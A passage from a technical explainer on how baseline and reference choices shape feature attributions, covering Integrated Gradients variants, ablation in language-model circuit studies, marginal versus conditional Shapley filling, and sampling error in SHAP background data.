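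The tests covered Integrated Gradients and two variants that replace its straight line from baseline to input with another path. Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients. Spectral Integrated Gradients, which Kim and colleagues developed, adds the image's coarse structure before its fine detail.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
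| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For Integrated Gradients, replacing the black baseline image with a blurred one nearly doubles the score. The best baseline depends on the method. Guided Integrated Gradients does best with the mean, and the spectral method with zero.

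Kim and colleagues conclude that their spectral method is robust to the choice of baseline, and its scores in the table do vary least. The choice also affects comparisons between methods. The spectral method leads Integrated Gradients by 0.189 with a zero baseline, but by only 0.010 with a blurred one. The paper's main comparison uses a black image as the baseline for both methods, so much of the spectral method's lead there may come from a baseline that suits Integrated Gradients badly. One network and 500 images are not enough to show how general this is.

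The effect of a baseline also depends on the network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests another variant on two image networks, EVA-02 and ResNet101. Baselines of one constant color mostly gave results close to those of a black image, but noise baselines did not. Uniform noise reduced the overlap between the highlighted region and the object by 31% on EVA-02, but gave the best overlap of any baseline on ResNet101. Noise from a standard normal distribution cut the overlap by three quarters on EVA-02 and hardly changed it on ResNet101.

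One exception among constant colors was giving each image its own random color, which made no difference on EVA-02 but made the explanations about a hundred times less stable on ResNet101. A baseline that works well on one network may therefore not work well on another.

### Expected Gradients

One response is to use many baselines. Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues published in 2021, averages the attributions over baselines drawn from a distribution $D$:

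$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')\bigr]$$

The baseline distribution $D$ is usually the training data. The attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over $D$. Averaging over baselines shrinks the blind spot, because a black pixel is guaranteed zero attribution only if it is black in every baseline.

Expected Gradients still depends on the distribution $D$. In the model $f = 10 - x_1 + x_2$, an applicant with no late payments gets an attribution for $x_1$ equal to the average number of late payments in $D$. The attribution is 0.5 if one person in ten has five late payments and the rest have none, and 2.5 if half have five. In any linear model, Expected Gradients gives the same result as Integrated Gradients with the average case as its baseline.

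For some models, Expected Gradients and a single average baseline can give different attributions. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x^2$, the input is 2, and half the data are at −1 and half at 1. The average case is 0, where the output is 0, so using it as the baseline gives an attribution of 4. Each real case has an output of 1, so Expected Gradients, which averages over real cases, gives 3. It thus avoids comparing the prediction with an average case that doesn't exist in the data.

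The population from which baselines are sampled also determines what the attributions add up to, as it does for credit applicants. If a network outputs 1 for slides with a tumor and 0 for the others, the attributions for a tumor slide add up to 0.5 when half the sampled baselines contain tumors, and to 1 when none do.

Later proposals make the choice of baseline more explicit. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) describes work in particle physics that averages over background events, which are collisions without the signal of interest. It also describes a method that gives more weight to baselines that meet suitability criteria. Averaging makes an explanation less dependent on one arbitrary baseline, but someone still has to decide which baselines to include and how much weight to give each.

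### A temperature network and an EEG network

In some sciences the baseline can express a specific research question. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, review an experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues from 2023. A network predicted the average global temperature from a map of temperatures for one year. The researchers explained its predictions with three baselines:

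- **0°C everywhere.** This asks why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C. The attributions covered broad areas of the tropics and subtropics, reflecting sunlight and the greenhouse effect.
- **The average map for 1850–1880.** This asks why 2022 was warmer than the preindustrial period. The attributions highlighted land and midlatitude oceans.
- **The map for 2025.** This asks why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than 2025. All the attributions were small.

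None of the three maps is wrong, but a reader who saw only the first and took it as an explanation of global warming would focus on the wrong regions.

Mamalakis and colleagues also found that Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical results when both used the same baseline. For that network, the baseline mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Higgs and colleagues add that the two methods are guaranteed to agree only when features do not interact.

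Zero can also be a poor default baseline for physical systems. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos defined by three equations. Multiplying inputs by gradients explains each forecast by comparison with the state in which all three variables are zero, which the system never visits in its normal motion. An average state may not be much better, because a weather system with many variables may never reach its average in all of them at once.

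The baseline sometimes matters less. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained a network to detect depression from electrical brain activity, using 19-electrode recordings from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. Integrated Gradients ranked the electrodes similarly with a zero-signal baseline and with a second baseline, which the paper's methods section describes as random noise and its results section as specific to each subject.

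This stability may partly come from averaging. Šarčević and Frid averaged the sizes of the attributions over time within each recording segment, then over people and five trained networks. A ranking of 19 electrodes can stay stable under that averaging even if the attributions at particular moments change a lot, and they found patterns over time too unstable to interpret. The two baselines may also have been nearly equivalent inputs for the network, both amounting to a recording with no useful signal. The network's outputs for the temperature baselines, by contrast, differed by up to 15 degrees.

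### Whether a baseline should be neutral

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero. The attributions then explain almost the whole output, rather than only its difference from a large baseline output. Researchers disagree about whether the output at the baseline should influence the choice.

Cui and Fan say a baseline should not be chosen by its output. They study networks that find objects in images and report a box around each one. Such a network outputs boxes and class scores even for a completely black image, and a box coordinate of zero means the edge of the image, not the absence of an object. Working back from a desired output to an input is also hardly possible in a deep network. They therefore let the user choose any image as the baseline, with black as the default, and interpret the result as explaining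 the difference between the outputs for the input image and the baseline.

Martino and Tschiatschek define the reference by the network's output alone. For a network that chooses among 1,000 classes, having no information means giving each class a probability of 0.1%. Their method starts at the photograph and changes it in small steps that move the network's probabilities towards this even distribution, then adds up the gradients along the path. The user no longer has to decide whether a black or gray image better represents a lack of information.

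A neutral output does not determine the individual attributions, because many inputs can have the same output. Martino and Tschiatschek's procedure produces one endpoint for each photograph, but that endpoint depends on the step-size limits and on how strongly the method favors smooth images. The output at that endpoint may not be evenly distributed across the classes, so they report the remaining gap. They also allow a reference whose output favors another class or is tied between two classes, so the user must again choose what to compare with.

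Cui and Fan have the stronger case for outputs such as coordinates or temperatures, where no value is naturally neutral. But a neutral baseline can still be useful for a classifier, even though one is hard to find for an object detector. If a black image already gives the class "dog" a high score, attributions relative to black will leave out most of the network's evidence for a dog. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave image networks pictures made up only of common replacement values and found that most of these pictures did lead to confident predictions. Publishing the network's output at the baseline would let readers see this problem, whichever rule the researchers used to choose the baseline.

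### Why tests do not pick a winner

Experiments can't easily show which baseline is best, because deletion and insertion tests also have to replace the missing pixels with some value, and that value affects the result.

Picard and colleagues prove this for linear models, where the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If the deletion test replaces a feature with zero, it removes $w_i x_i$ from the output, so methods that rank features by this product score best, including Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature, the output changes by $w_i / 2$ on average, whatever the feature's value. Saliency and SmoothGrad then score best because they report gradients without multiplying them by the input.

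For example, let $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and take the input (1, 5). Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ appears more important. Adding noise to a feature changes the output by an average of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, which reverses the ranking. The model is linear and both calculations are exact, so more images or a more accurate integral would not make the two tests agree.

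Picard and colleagues found the same problem in a large network, ResNet50. They used the deletion test to rank more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, filling in the deleted pixels with constant colors, noise, shuffled patches or other replacements. The ranking depended heavily on which replacement they used.

The insertion test gave more consistent rankings, but for a bad reason. It mostly rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data. The test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, which is unlike any training image, and about 80% of the score builds up while the images are still far from realistic. In the deletion test, about 80% of the score comes from images that are still fairly realistic.

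A good replacement would remove information without producing a strange image. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both well. They propose optimizing an image so that the network's last layer before the output shows no activity. This improves the trade-off, but the replacement differs between networks.

A combined score does not fully solve the problem either. Blücher and colleagues proposed the combined score SRG to make rankings more consistent, but Picard and colleagues found that it only partly succeeded when they included more methods and replacements. DiffID also combines insertion and deletion, so the ImageNet scores show how Integrated Gradients did under one test design but do not establish that blurring is the right definition of absence.

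A test can also favor a method that resembles it. Martino and Tschiatschek used blurring to remove pixels in their tests. Among the existing methods, Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path runs from a blurred image to a sharp one, had the best insertion and deletion scores. They suggest that the shared use of blurring is a likely reason. Vu and colleagues evaluate their opposite-class baseline by starting from patches of the opposite class and adding patches from the tumor slide. This test measures how well an explanation distinguishes the two classes, but it cannot show that the opposite class is the best comparison.

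Researchers have three main ways to avoid these tests, and each has its own limits:

- **Retraining.** Researchers can replace the top-ranked pixels in all the images and train the network again, so that it learns to ignore the replacement value. But the result then describes a new network, not the one they wanted to explain.
- **Comparison with the object's location.** Researchers can check whether the highlighted pixels lie on the object. This needs no replacement value, but Cui and Fan object that it assumes the network looks where a person would. A network that recognizes boats by the water around them would make a correct explanation look bad.
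- **Checking the sum.** Cui and Fan prefer to measure how closely the attributions add up to the difference in output. This detects errors in the calculation, but exact attributions pass the check with any baseline.

### Replacement values inside language models

Researchers face the same choice when they study which components of a language model, such as attention heads, produce a certain behavior. They replace a component's activation, the numbers it outputs while the model processes a prompt, and see how the model's answer changes. They call a small set of components that accounts for the behavior a circuit.

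*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes several replacements for a component's activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation uses its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on another prompt. According to the paper, zero is an arbitrary value for the model, since nothing in training makes it a neutral state.

Suppose a component adds 5 points to the score of the correct next word on one prompt and 4 points on an average prompt. If the rest of the model does not change in response, zero ablation lowers the score by 5 and mean ablation lowers it by 1. Substituting the component's output from another prompt, where it adds 7 points, raises the score by 2. The component looks essential, nearly irrelevant or slightly harmful, depending on the replacement.

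Zero ablation measures everything a component contributes, including what it contributes on every prompt. Mean ablation measures how its contribution on a given prompt differs from its average. Resampling measures how much the component accounts for the difference between two particular prompts. In practice, later components also react to the change, and they may behave abnormally when they receive a value that never occurred in training, so a large effect from zero ablation can also be a sign of disruption.

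Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that adding noise to a prompt could point to different components than swapping some of its words. In 2024 Miller and colleagues found that scores for how well a circuit reproduces the full model depend on details of the replacement method.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compares baselines for a method that uses Integrated Gradients to find a circuit, the set of important connections in a language model. In one set of results, the circuit had a size of 16 when the baseline used values from another prompt, 28 when it used averages, and 33 when it used a separate average for each position in the prompt. The error was about 0.2 for the first two circuits and 0.41 for the third. In another set, the choice of baseline hardly mattered, with sizes of 25, 24 and 22 and nearly equal errors.

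The effect also depends on how much of the model the researcher replaces. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied a small language model with GPT-2's architecture. Removing 13 components was typically enough to change a prediction, while keeping only eight at the position in question and setting the rest to zero was enough to preserve it. The choice between zero, average and resampled values changed the result by 30 percentage points in a test that keeps only the circuit, but by only seven in a test that removes the circuit. The larger effect in the first test makes sense because keeping only a circuit means replacing almost everything else.

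*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) finds a similar sensitivity in Llama models adapted to new languages. When the models kept only selected attention heads, their accuracy varied more if the other heads were replaced with zeros (zero ablation) than with averages. The paper treats zero ablation as the harsher test and uses it only to check its main results.

The choice of baseline can determine whether there is a finding at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which a circuit had an advantage under resampling. The advantage disappeared with zeros and was not statistically significant with averages.

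However, two different lists of components can come from the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a word from earlier in a text. They grouped the words by how common they were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits contained different connections, but a circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in the circuits for most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

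The same could be true of circuits that differ because one researcher used averages and another used values from other prompts. To find out, the researchers would have to test each circuit with both replacements. If each circuit works equally well under both, the two lists of components probably describe the same computation. If a circuit works only with the replacement that produced it, its list depends on that choice as much as on the model.

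## Filling in missing features when data are thin

Choosing a reference determines which rows can stand in for the unknown features, but not whether those rows have to fit the known ones. Suppose the software knows that an applicant is 22 years old and needs a value for the length of the credit history. It could take the history of any applicant in the reference, including one of 30 years, or only the histories of other 22-year-olds. The first method is *marginal filling*, which all the credit examples so far have used. The second is *conditional filling*. Their value functions are

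$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\right] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(R) \mid R_S = x_S\right]$$

The vertical bar means that the second average includes only reference rows that match the explained input on every feature in $S$. Sarpong and Commey note that the two functions agree only when the features are independent. Otherwise, the same model, input and reference data can produce two different explanations.

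### A feature and its copy

Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and both average 0. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Known features | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Marginal filling then takes $x_1$ from any row, which gives an average of 0. Conditional filling uses only rows where $x_2$ is 1, and in those rows $x_1$ is also 1.

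Marginal filling gives attributions of (1, 0), because $x_1$ adds 1 in both orders and $x_2$ adds nothing. Conditional filling gives (1/2, 1/2), because whichever feature enters first adds 1 and the other adds nothing.

Weaker correlations give results in between. Suppose the two features are linearly related, with the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$. Knowing that $x_2$ is 1 then raises the expected value of $x_1$ to $\rho$, and conditional filling gives $1 - \rho/2$ to $x_1$ and $\rho/2$ to $x_2$. With a correlation of 0.6, the unused feature $x_2$ gets 0.3.

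### The case for marginal filling

Janzing and colleagues use a version of this example to argue that conditional filling is a mistake. Typing a new value into one field of a program doesn't change the other fields, even if the facts they record are correlated. To find out what an input does to the output, the software should set the known inputs and let the others vary as they usually do. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal averages were the right target and warn against "improving" them.

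Their experiments add little to this argument because they measure each method's error in linear models against the attribution $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, which marginal filling gives by definition.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a linear model trained on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional filling still gave the other seven nonzero attributions. Someone who had kept a sensitive feature out of a model could wrongly conclude from such attributions that the model used it.

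Conditional filling can also give a feature's attribution the wrong sign. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model $f = 100x + y$ and three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ always raises the output, but the attribution of $y$ is about +16 for the input (1, 0) and −8 for (1, 1). This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$ in these data, so $y = 0$ is associated with a high output.

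Conditional filling also poses a legal problem for lenders. The main reason in a credit refusal letter could be a factor that the lender never scored, which the commentary on Regulation B rules out.

### The case for conditional filling

The objection to marginal filling is that it gives the model impossible cases, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) points out that the model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be meaningless.

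Frye and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an outlier detector. In their artificial data, all 20 features of a normal row are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features follow the opposite value, so a correct explanation should rank those five highest. With marginal filling, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when there was very little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level, because the method had created outliers by combining features from rows of zeros and rows of ones. Conditional filling failed far less often. But Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution because they had generated the data themselves, so this result doesn't show how well conditional filling works when someone has to estimate the distribution.

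Marginal filling can also give different attributions for two models that agree on every possible case. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two features record the same quantity in different units, so that $x_1 = 2x_2$. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ then both equal $21x_2$, and both output 21 for the input (2, 1). If both features average zero, marginal filling attributes 20 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ in the first model, but 2 to $x_1$ and 19 to $x_2$ in the second. Conditional filling attributes 10.5 to each feature in both models.

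A company could exploit this to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. With marginal filling, the attribution of sex fell to zero, but conditional filling gave similar attributions for both networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal filling had hidden a remaining bias.

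The zero correctly describes the new network's formula. The two networks could also agree so often because sex had changed few predictions. A conditional attribution to sex cannot show whether a model uses a stand-in for sex or a feature that differs between men and women for other reasons. Such an attribution gives a regulator grounds to investigate further, but it doesn't establish discrimination.

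Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, measured how often impossible inputs arise in a simulated loan decision. The two features were age and life stage, and age fully determined life stage. The model used only age for possible applicants, but its output also changed with life stage when the two didn't match. Marginal filling led to an impossible combination, such as a 35-year-old labeled "older", for 31.8% of the sets of known features, compared with 4.8% for an estimated form of conditional filling. As the researchers made the model react more strongly to impossible inputs, attributions from marginal filling ranked life stage above age increasingly often. Because they designed the model to react this way, the test shows how bad the problem can get but not how bad it usually is.

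### Explaining the model or the data

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that such explanations generally fail to serve their purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that marginal filling makes sense for understanding a particular model, and conditional filling for learning about the world from data.

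For the first purpose, they trained a linear model of default risk on Lending Club loans. Simulated applicants then had their highest-ranked features replaced with the average, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from marginal filling. This was guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution equals the amount the output changes when that feature moves to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal filling describes the model's formula, but not that a real applicant could change one feature without changing others.

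For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional filling found more of the 40 genes than marginal filling did at every point in the ranking, because it credited genes that the lasso had dropped. However, marginal filling did about as well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while conditional filling took six hours.

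Frye and colleagues provide further evidence that conditional filling describes the data. They trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs, then trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of those features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature closely matched that feature's conditional attribution.

Chen and colleagues' distinction resolves much of the dispute. An applicant who asks why a lender's model produced a score wants to know about that model, so marginal filling is the better default, with a check for impossible inputs. A biologist looking for genes to test cares little about which of two correlated genes a lasso kept.

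But conditional filling also requires analysts to choose which features to include in the explanation. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model of mortality risk. When they included it in the explanation, it still received credit, and the other features received less. In principle, an analyst could therefore reduce any feature's attribution by adding correlated features that the model does not use.

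### Why thin data hurt conditional filling most

Marginal filling can use every reference row for every set of known features. Conditional filling can use only rows that match, and there are fewer of these with each feature that becomes known. Ten yes-or-no features have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations, so 1,000 rows average fewer than one per combination. If the answers are independent and evenly split, the number of matching rows falls as follows:

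| Features known | Rows for marginal filling | Expected rows for conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 31 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 |

In a random order of ten features, each feature is equally likely to enter after any number of the others, from zero to nine. Half the time, therefore, at least five features are already known when it enters, and conditional filling compares an average over about 31 rows or fewer with an average over about half as many.

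Real answers are rarely spread so evenly. People who have used one drug are more likely to have used another, so some combinations are common and others may not occur. Frye and colleagues could take conditional averages for their ten drug features directly from matching rows. Someone with an unusual combination might have no matching rows, but they reported averages over many people, which mostly reflect common combinations.

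Numerical features make this worse because exact matches are rare even for one feature. A bank is unlikely to have a second customer with an income of exactly $112,643. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in the explained row is unique, every feature gets the same attribution, whatever the model does. Once any feature is known, the only matching row is the explained row itself, so the first feature to enter receives the whole difference between that row's prediction and the average prediction, and the others receive nothing. Each feature enters first equally often, so averaging over all orders gives them equal attributions.

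Zhao and colleagues compute attributions for the model $f = 10x_2$, using 100 rows and two independent features that average zero. They explain the row (5, 1), whose output is 10. Under either kind of filling, the correct attributions are 0 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$. Estimates from matching rows are instead about 5 and 5, because no other row has an $x_1$ of 5. An ordinary row such as (0.3, 1) would have the same problem if no other row had an $x_1$ of 0.3.

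### Remedies and their errors

Every remedy uses an assumption to make up for missing rows. Zhao and colleagues split the resulting error in two. Let $\hat\phi^{(N)}$ be the attribution estimated from $N$ rows, $\hat\phi^{(\infty)}$ the value that the same method would reach with unlimited data, and $\phi$ the correct conditional attribution. Then

$$\hat\phi^{(N)} - \phi = \bigl(\hat\phi^{(N)} - \hat\phi^{(\infty)}\bigr) + \bigl(\hat\phi^{(\infty)} - \phi\bigr)$$

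The first bracket is the error from having too few rows, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The second is the error from the method's assumptions, and more data won't reduce it. Stronger assumptions usually reduce the first error and increase the second.

The strongest common assumption is that the features are independent, which turns conditional filling into marginal filling. This requires no matching rows, but in the example with the copied feature, $x_2$ gets an attribution of 0 instead of 1/2, however much data there is. Some software also fills in each unknown feature separately, which breaks the links among the unknown features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can change even the sum of the attributions. Suppose two features are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. The average output is 0.5 over real rows, but 0.25 if the software draws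 the two values separately. The attributions for the input (1, 1) then add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

A milder remedy is to accept rows that nearly match. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting a value as a match if it was within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. The two cutoffs gave different attributions, and they saw no clear way to choose between them. A narrow cutoff leaves few rows, while a wide one includes people who are not comparable. With several features, someone also has to decide how many years of credit history should count as much as $10,000 of income when measuring distance. Aas and colleagues proposed giving closer rows more weight instead of using a cutoff, but their method still needs a setting for how quickly the weights fall with distance.

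Another approach is to fit a model of how the features depend on one another. The simplest such model assumes a multivariate normal distribution, which requires estimating only the features' averages, spreads and correlations. In the two-feature example above, an error of 0.2 in the estimated correlation moves 0.1 of the credit from one feature to the other. If the relationship is curved, the estimate may stay wrong no matter how many rows are available.

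Frye and colleagues fitted neural networks instead. One network generates plausible values for the unknown features. The other, called a surrogate, directly predicts the output of the original model from the known features. To compare them, they measured the average squared difference between the model's output on the complete row and the estimate from the known features:

| Data | Marginal filling | Generated values | Surrogate | Exact conditional average |
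|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | Unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | Unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | Unknown |

Even perfect conditional filling has some minimum error, because the known features don't fully determine the output. On the drug data, the surrogate came very close to that minimum. For the other datasets the minimum is unknown, so the table can't show how much of the error was avoidable. The measure also favors conditional filling by construction, so the high errors of marginal filling are not evidence that it describes the model badly. A practical drawback of the surrogate is that every new model needs its own.

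Some of these methods can be too slow to use. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did not compare methods that need a generative model, because payment-screening systems often have to respond within milliseconds. Their version of conditional filling gave more weight to nearby rows.

An analyst can also group related features and give each group a single attribution. If $x_1$ and its copy form one group, the group gets 1 under both kinds of filling, and nobody has to decide how to divide the credit. Three groups have only eight possible sets, compared with 1,024 for ten separate features. But the explanation no longer shows which member of a group mattered, and conditional filling still needs rows that match on every feature in a known group. Grouping can also change the total credit that features receive. For the model $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with an input of three ones and a baseline of three zeros,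 each feature gets 1/3 when treated separately. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a group, the pair gets 1/2 instead of 2/3.

Finally, software can enforce known rules. Lee and colleagues take these rules from the design of a database, from the query that produced the table and from the data. If age determines life stage, their software never combines an age of 35 with "older". This removed every impossible combination in their loan test. But enforcing rules can also give credit to a feature that the model never uses. In the example with the copied feature, requiring the two values to match would again give (1/2, 1/2).

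Rules that software finds in a small table may hold only by chance. If every applicant has a different age, age appears to determine everything else in the table. Lee and colleagues warn that false rules would carry over into the explanations, and they ask users to check the rules. In their own example, only one applicant is 35, so in one mode the software infers that person's employment status and total transactions from age alone.

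### A range instead of a single score

If the data can't determine the reference population precisely, an analyst can report every score that is compatible with what is known. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, work this out for models that accept or reject a case based on yes-or-no features. They assume that the features are independent, so marginal and conditional filling agree. The population is then fully described by the probability $p_i$ that each feature $i$ is a yes. If each probability lies somewhere between $a_i$ and $b_i$, the possible populations form a box $I$, and the range for a feature is

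$$\left[\min_{p \in I} \phi_i(p),\ \max_{p \in I} \phi_i(p)\right]$$

One of their examples is equivalent to a lender that accepts anyone with at most one of three warning flags, x, y and z. For an applicant with no flags, the attribution of flag z is

$$\phi_z = \tfrac{1}{6}\,p_z\,(3p_x + 3p_y - 4p_x p_y)$$

Suppose half of all applicants have flag x, half have flag y, and the lender knows only that between a quarter and three quarters have flag z. If a quarter have z, its attribution is 0.08 and the other two flags' are 0.15 each. If three quarters have it, z's attribution is 0.25 and the others' are 0.19 each, because not having z is more informative when most applicants have it. So z may be either the most or the least important of the three flags.

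Finding such a range only requires checking the corners of the box, where every probability is at one end of its interval, because the attribution is linear in each probability separately. But the number of corners doubles with each feature, from 256 for eight features to over a million for 20. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attribution can reach a given value is NP-complete, even for decision trees, so no algorithm is efficient in every case unless P equals NP. Deciding whether an attribution can change sign is also NP-complete. By contrast, a single attribution for a decision tree is easy to compute when the probabilities are known.

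They tested the approach on California housing data with 20,640 rows and eight features converted to yes-or-no values. To imitate thin data, they drew five samples of a given size and estimated each probability from them. The box extended one standard deviation on either side of the median estimate. They computed the ranges for 20 cases with a decision tree that predicted whether house values were above average.

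In one case, with samples of about 80 rows, the ranges for income and closeness to the ocean overlapped. Closeness to the ocean ranked first at 252 corners of the box and income at the other four. With samples of about 1,300 rows, the ranges no longer overlapped. But the top three features still depended on the assumed population in four of the 20 cases at about 1,300 rows, and the full ranking still did in ten cases at about 2,600.

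Overlapping ranges do not always mean that two features can swap ranks, since both scores depend on the same probabilities. In the case just described, the range for housing age overlapped those for longitude, latitude and population, but housing age never ranked below any of them. An analyst therefore has to compare the two scores at each corner, not just their ranges.

These ranges are not confidence intervals, because it is unknown how likely the box is to contain the true population. They also cover only uncertainty about how common each feature is, not about how features are related. Cifuentes and colleagues start by assuming independence, partly because even single scores become hard to compute for very simple models once features depend on one another. But they see no reason to expect independence in the housing data, and latitude and longitude are clearly related along California's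 slanting coast. Assuming independence can make a range look more certain than it should. For the model $f = x_1$, the unused copy $x_2$ would get a range from 0 to 0, although conditional filling would give it half the credit.

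## Random background samples and unstable rankings

Even when a lender has records on thousands of applicants, its software may compare each case with only a few of them. According to the SHAP library's documentation, one of its tools for filling in missing features uses at most 100 background rows by default. A second run with another random 100 rows can produce a different list of reasons for the same decision.

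When the software draws another 100 rows from the same reference group, the estimated attributions change but the correct ones don't. A larger sample reduces this variation. It doesn't reduce the change caused by switching reference groups, because switching changes the correct attributions themselves.

### The size of the error

In a linear model, the software estimates the attribution of feature $i$ from $\bar R_i$, the feature's average over $K$ randomly drawn background rows:

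$$\hat\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar R_i)$$

The applicant's own value $x_i$ is fixed, so all the noise comes from $\bar R_i$. If the feature has a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ in the reference group, the average of $K$ independent rows has a standard deviation of $\sigma_i/\sqrt K$. Multiplying by the weight gives the typical error of the attribution:

$$\mathrm{SD}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{|w_i|\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt K}$$

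In the worked example, credit history has a weight of 2 points per year. If its standard deviation is 6 years, the typical error is 2 × 6 / √100 = 1.2 points with 100 rows and 0.38 points with 1,000, so ten times as many rows reduce the error by a factor of only about three.

An error of 1.2 points is enough to swap the ranking of two reasons with similar attributions. Suppose an applicant earns $27,500 and has a credit history of 3 years. Compared with the averages of all applicants, $50,000 and 8 years, the correct attributions are −9 for income and −10 for history, so history is the main reason. If incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, the income attribution also has a typical error of 1.2 points. When the two errors are independent, the difference between the attributions has a standard deviation of 1.2 × √2 = 1.7 points, which is larger than the 1-point gap between them.

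With normally distributed errors, income would then come first in 28% of runs, and two runs would disagree about the main reason 40% of the time. With 1,000 rows, those figures would fall to 3% and 6%. The swaps would be rarer if people with higher incomes tended to have longer histories, because the two errors would usually go in the same direction.

In a linear model, the error doesn't depend on the applicant's values, so every applicant compared with the same 100 rows gets the same error. If those rows happen to contain unusually long credit histories, every applicant's history will look worse than it should in the lender's letters.

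For other models, Merrick and Taly calculate the error from the one-to-one comparisons. An attribution against a sample of $K$ rows is the average of the attributions against each row, so its standard error is the standard deviation of those $K$ attributions divided by $\sqrt K$. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves a similar averaging rule and uses it to correct DeepSHAP, a neural network method that originally compared each case only with the average input.

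The standard error is largest for features whose effects vary most between references. In the bicycle example, positive and negative comparisons mostly cancelled for the hour of the day, so a small sample could easily give the wrong sign. To check whether two features might swap ranks, an analyst can take the difference between their attributions in each comparison and calculate the standard error of the average difference, which also accounts for correlation between their errors.

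### Rare values

A confidence interval can be badly wrong when a rare value matters. If 1% of people belong to some category, the probability that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Suppose 1% of applicants have been bankrupt and the model deducts 50 points for it. Compared with all applicants, someone who has never been bankrupt should get an attribution of +0.5 for this feature. But 37% of random samples of 100 applicants contain no one who has been bankrupt, so the attribution is 0. Another 37% contain exactly one, which gives the correct attribution, and the remaining 26% contain two or more, which gives at least +1.

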